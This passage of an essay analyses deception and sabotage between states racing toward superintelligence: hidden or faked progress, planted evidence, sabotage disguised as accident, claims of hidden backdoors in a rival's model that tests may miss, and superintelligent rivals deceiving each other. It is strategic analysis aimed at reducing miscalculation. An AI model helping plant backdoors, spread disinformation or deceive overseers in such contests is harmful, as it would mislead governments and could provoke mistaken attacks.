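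### Faked and hidden progress

A state has reason to hide its progress, since a project that looks weak is less likely to attract sabotage. The AI Frontiers article predicts that governments will spread disinformation for this purpose, possibly with help from advanced AI. In the example, suppose the 10 secret projects disguised themselves so well that the agency flagged only one of them. The agency would then have 20 suspects, one of them dangerous, so the chance that a suspect was dangerous would be 5 percent, the same as for a project chosen at random.

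Faking progress is more dangerous for the state that does it. A government might exaggerate its progress to gain concessions or impress allies, but this could provoke an attack on its real laboratories. A third party could, without sharing that risk, plant evidence that one power was about to achieve superintelligence and wait for another to sabotage the project. This would be a milder version of catalytic war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that rumours of a data centre being fortified could raise fears.

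Sabotage may seem to need less proof than nuclear retaliation because it kills fewer people, but a lower standard of proof lets a deceiver cause more mistaken attacks. If a state sabotaged any project that was at least 30 percent likely to be dangerous, it could make up to 2.3 mistaken attacks for each correct one. That is about 21 times the limit in the nuclear example, where the 90 percent threshold allowed one mistaken response for every nine correct ones.

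Better spying could again let a deceiver plant more fakes. With nine dangerous projects among its suspects, an agency using the 30 percent threshold would tolerate 21 false ones. It already makes 19 honest mistakes, so a deceiver could add only two fakes. If the agency reduced its honest mistakes to five, a deceiver could add 16 before the agency had reason to stop acting on its suspicions. The agency could protect itself by requiring stronger evidence.

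Sabotage could be hard to distinguish from an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs can produce unexpected results even without an attack, which would help a saboteur go unnoticed. A developer might therefore blame its own engineers for damage a rival had done. After discovering one real attack, it might instead blame the rival for an ordinary failure.

Merely claiming to have sabotaged a rival's model could work. Delaney suggests that China might say it had planted a hidden flaw in an American model, leaving the United States afraid to use the model for sensitive military work. Tests might not disprove the claim, because they can miss a backdoor. If the model helped run a warning system, the system's users could lose trust in accurate warnings even if the rival had never tampered with the model.

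These errors could also involve nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on it might seem more aggressive than the attacker intended. If a data centre supported both an AI project and missile warning, a cyberattack meant to delay the project could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Keeping the two in separate facilities would reduce this risk, as would telling rivals what each facility was for. But rivals would have reason to doubt this, since a state could protect an AI project by claiming that it was part of the warning system.

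### Equal and unequal rivals

Two equally capable superintelligences would each be good at finding faults and exposing fakes. Each would also know that its rival could reason equally well, but would not know the rival's secret methods. Failures might then be rare, and most of them might be engineered rather than accidental. A rival hiding its preparations might be a greater concern than one faking a missile attack.

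If one side is far ahead, deception becomes easier for it and harder for its rival. Suppose each of the weaker state's checks has a 2 percent chance of exposing a fake, rather than the 20 percent in the earlier example. A fake would then survive ten independent checks about 82 percent of the time, rather than 11 percent. If the weaker state tried to deceive the stronger one, and each check had a 60 percent chance of exposing the fake, it would survive only about once in 10,000 attempts. These figures hold only if ability matters equally at every check. The Go experiments, in which weak programs beat a much stronger one, give some reason to doubt that.

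The stronger state would gain more by hiding preparations for a real attack, or the size of its AI lead, than by faking an attack on a nuclear-armed rival. The weaker state would know this and might distrust even accurate reassurance. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

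It is uncertain how unequal the rivals would become. Some critics believe that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a short lead into a very large one. Delaney stresses that the size of the gap matters more than who reaches superintelligence first. If the second state stayed close behind, it might always be able to understand its rival's deceptions.

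The argument that engineered misperception would replace accidental error applies poorly to the weaker state in an unequal pair. That state would face a rival very good at deception, and it would still suffer accidental errors because it lacked superintelligent operators of its own. Suppose its accidental failures stayed at 1 percent a year while engineered ones rose from 0.05 to 0.5 percent. Engineered misperception would then cause a third of its failures, and its total risk would rise from 1.05 to 1.5 percent. The stronger state could reduce the risk to both countries by sharing its tools for finding faults, since a mistaken retaliation would hit the stronger state, but the weaker one would have to trust software supplied by a rival it feared.
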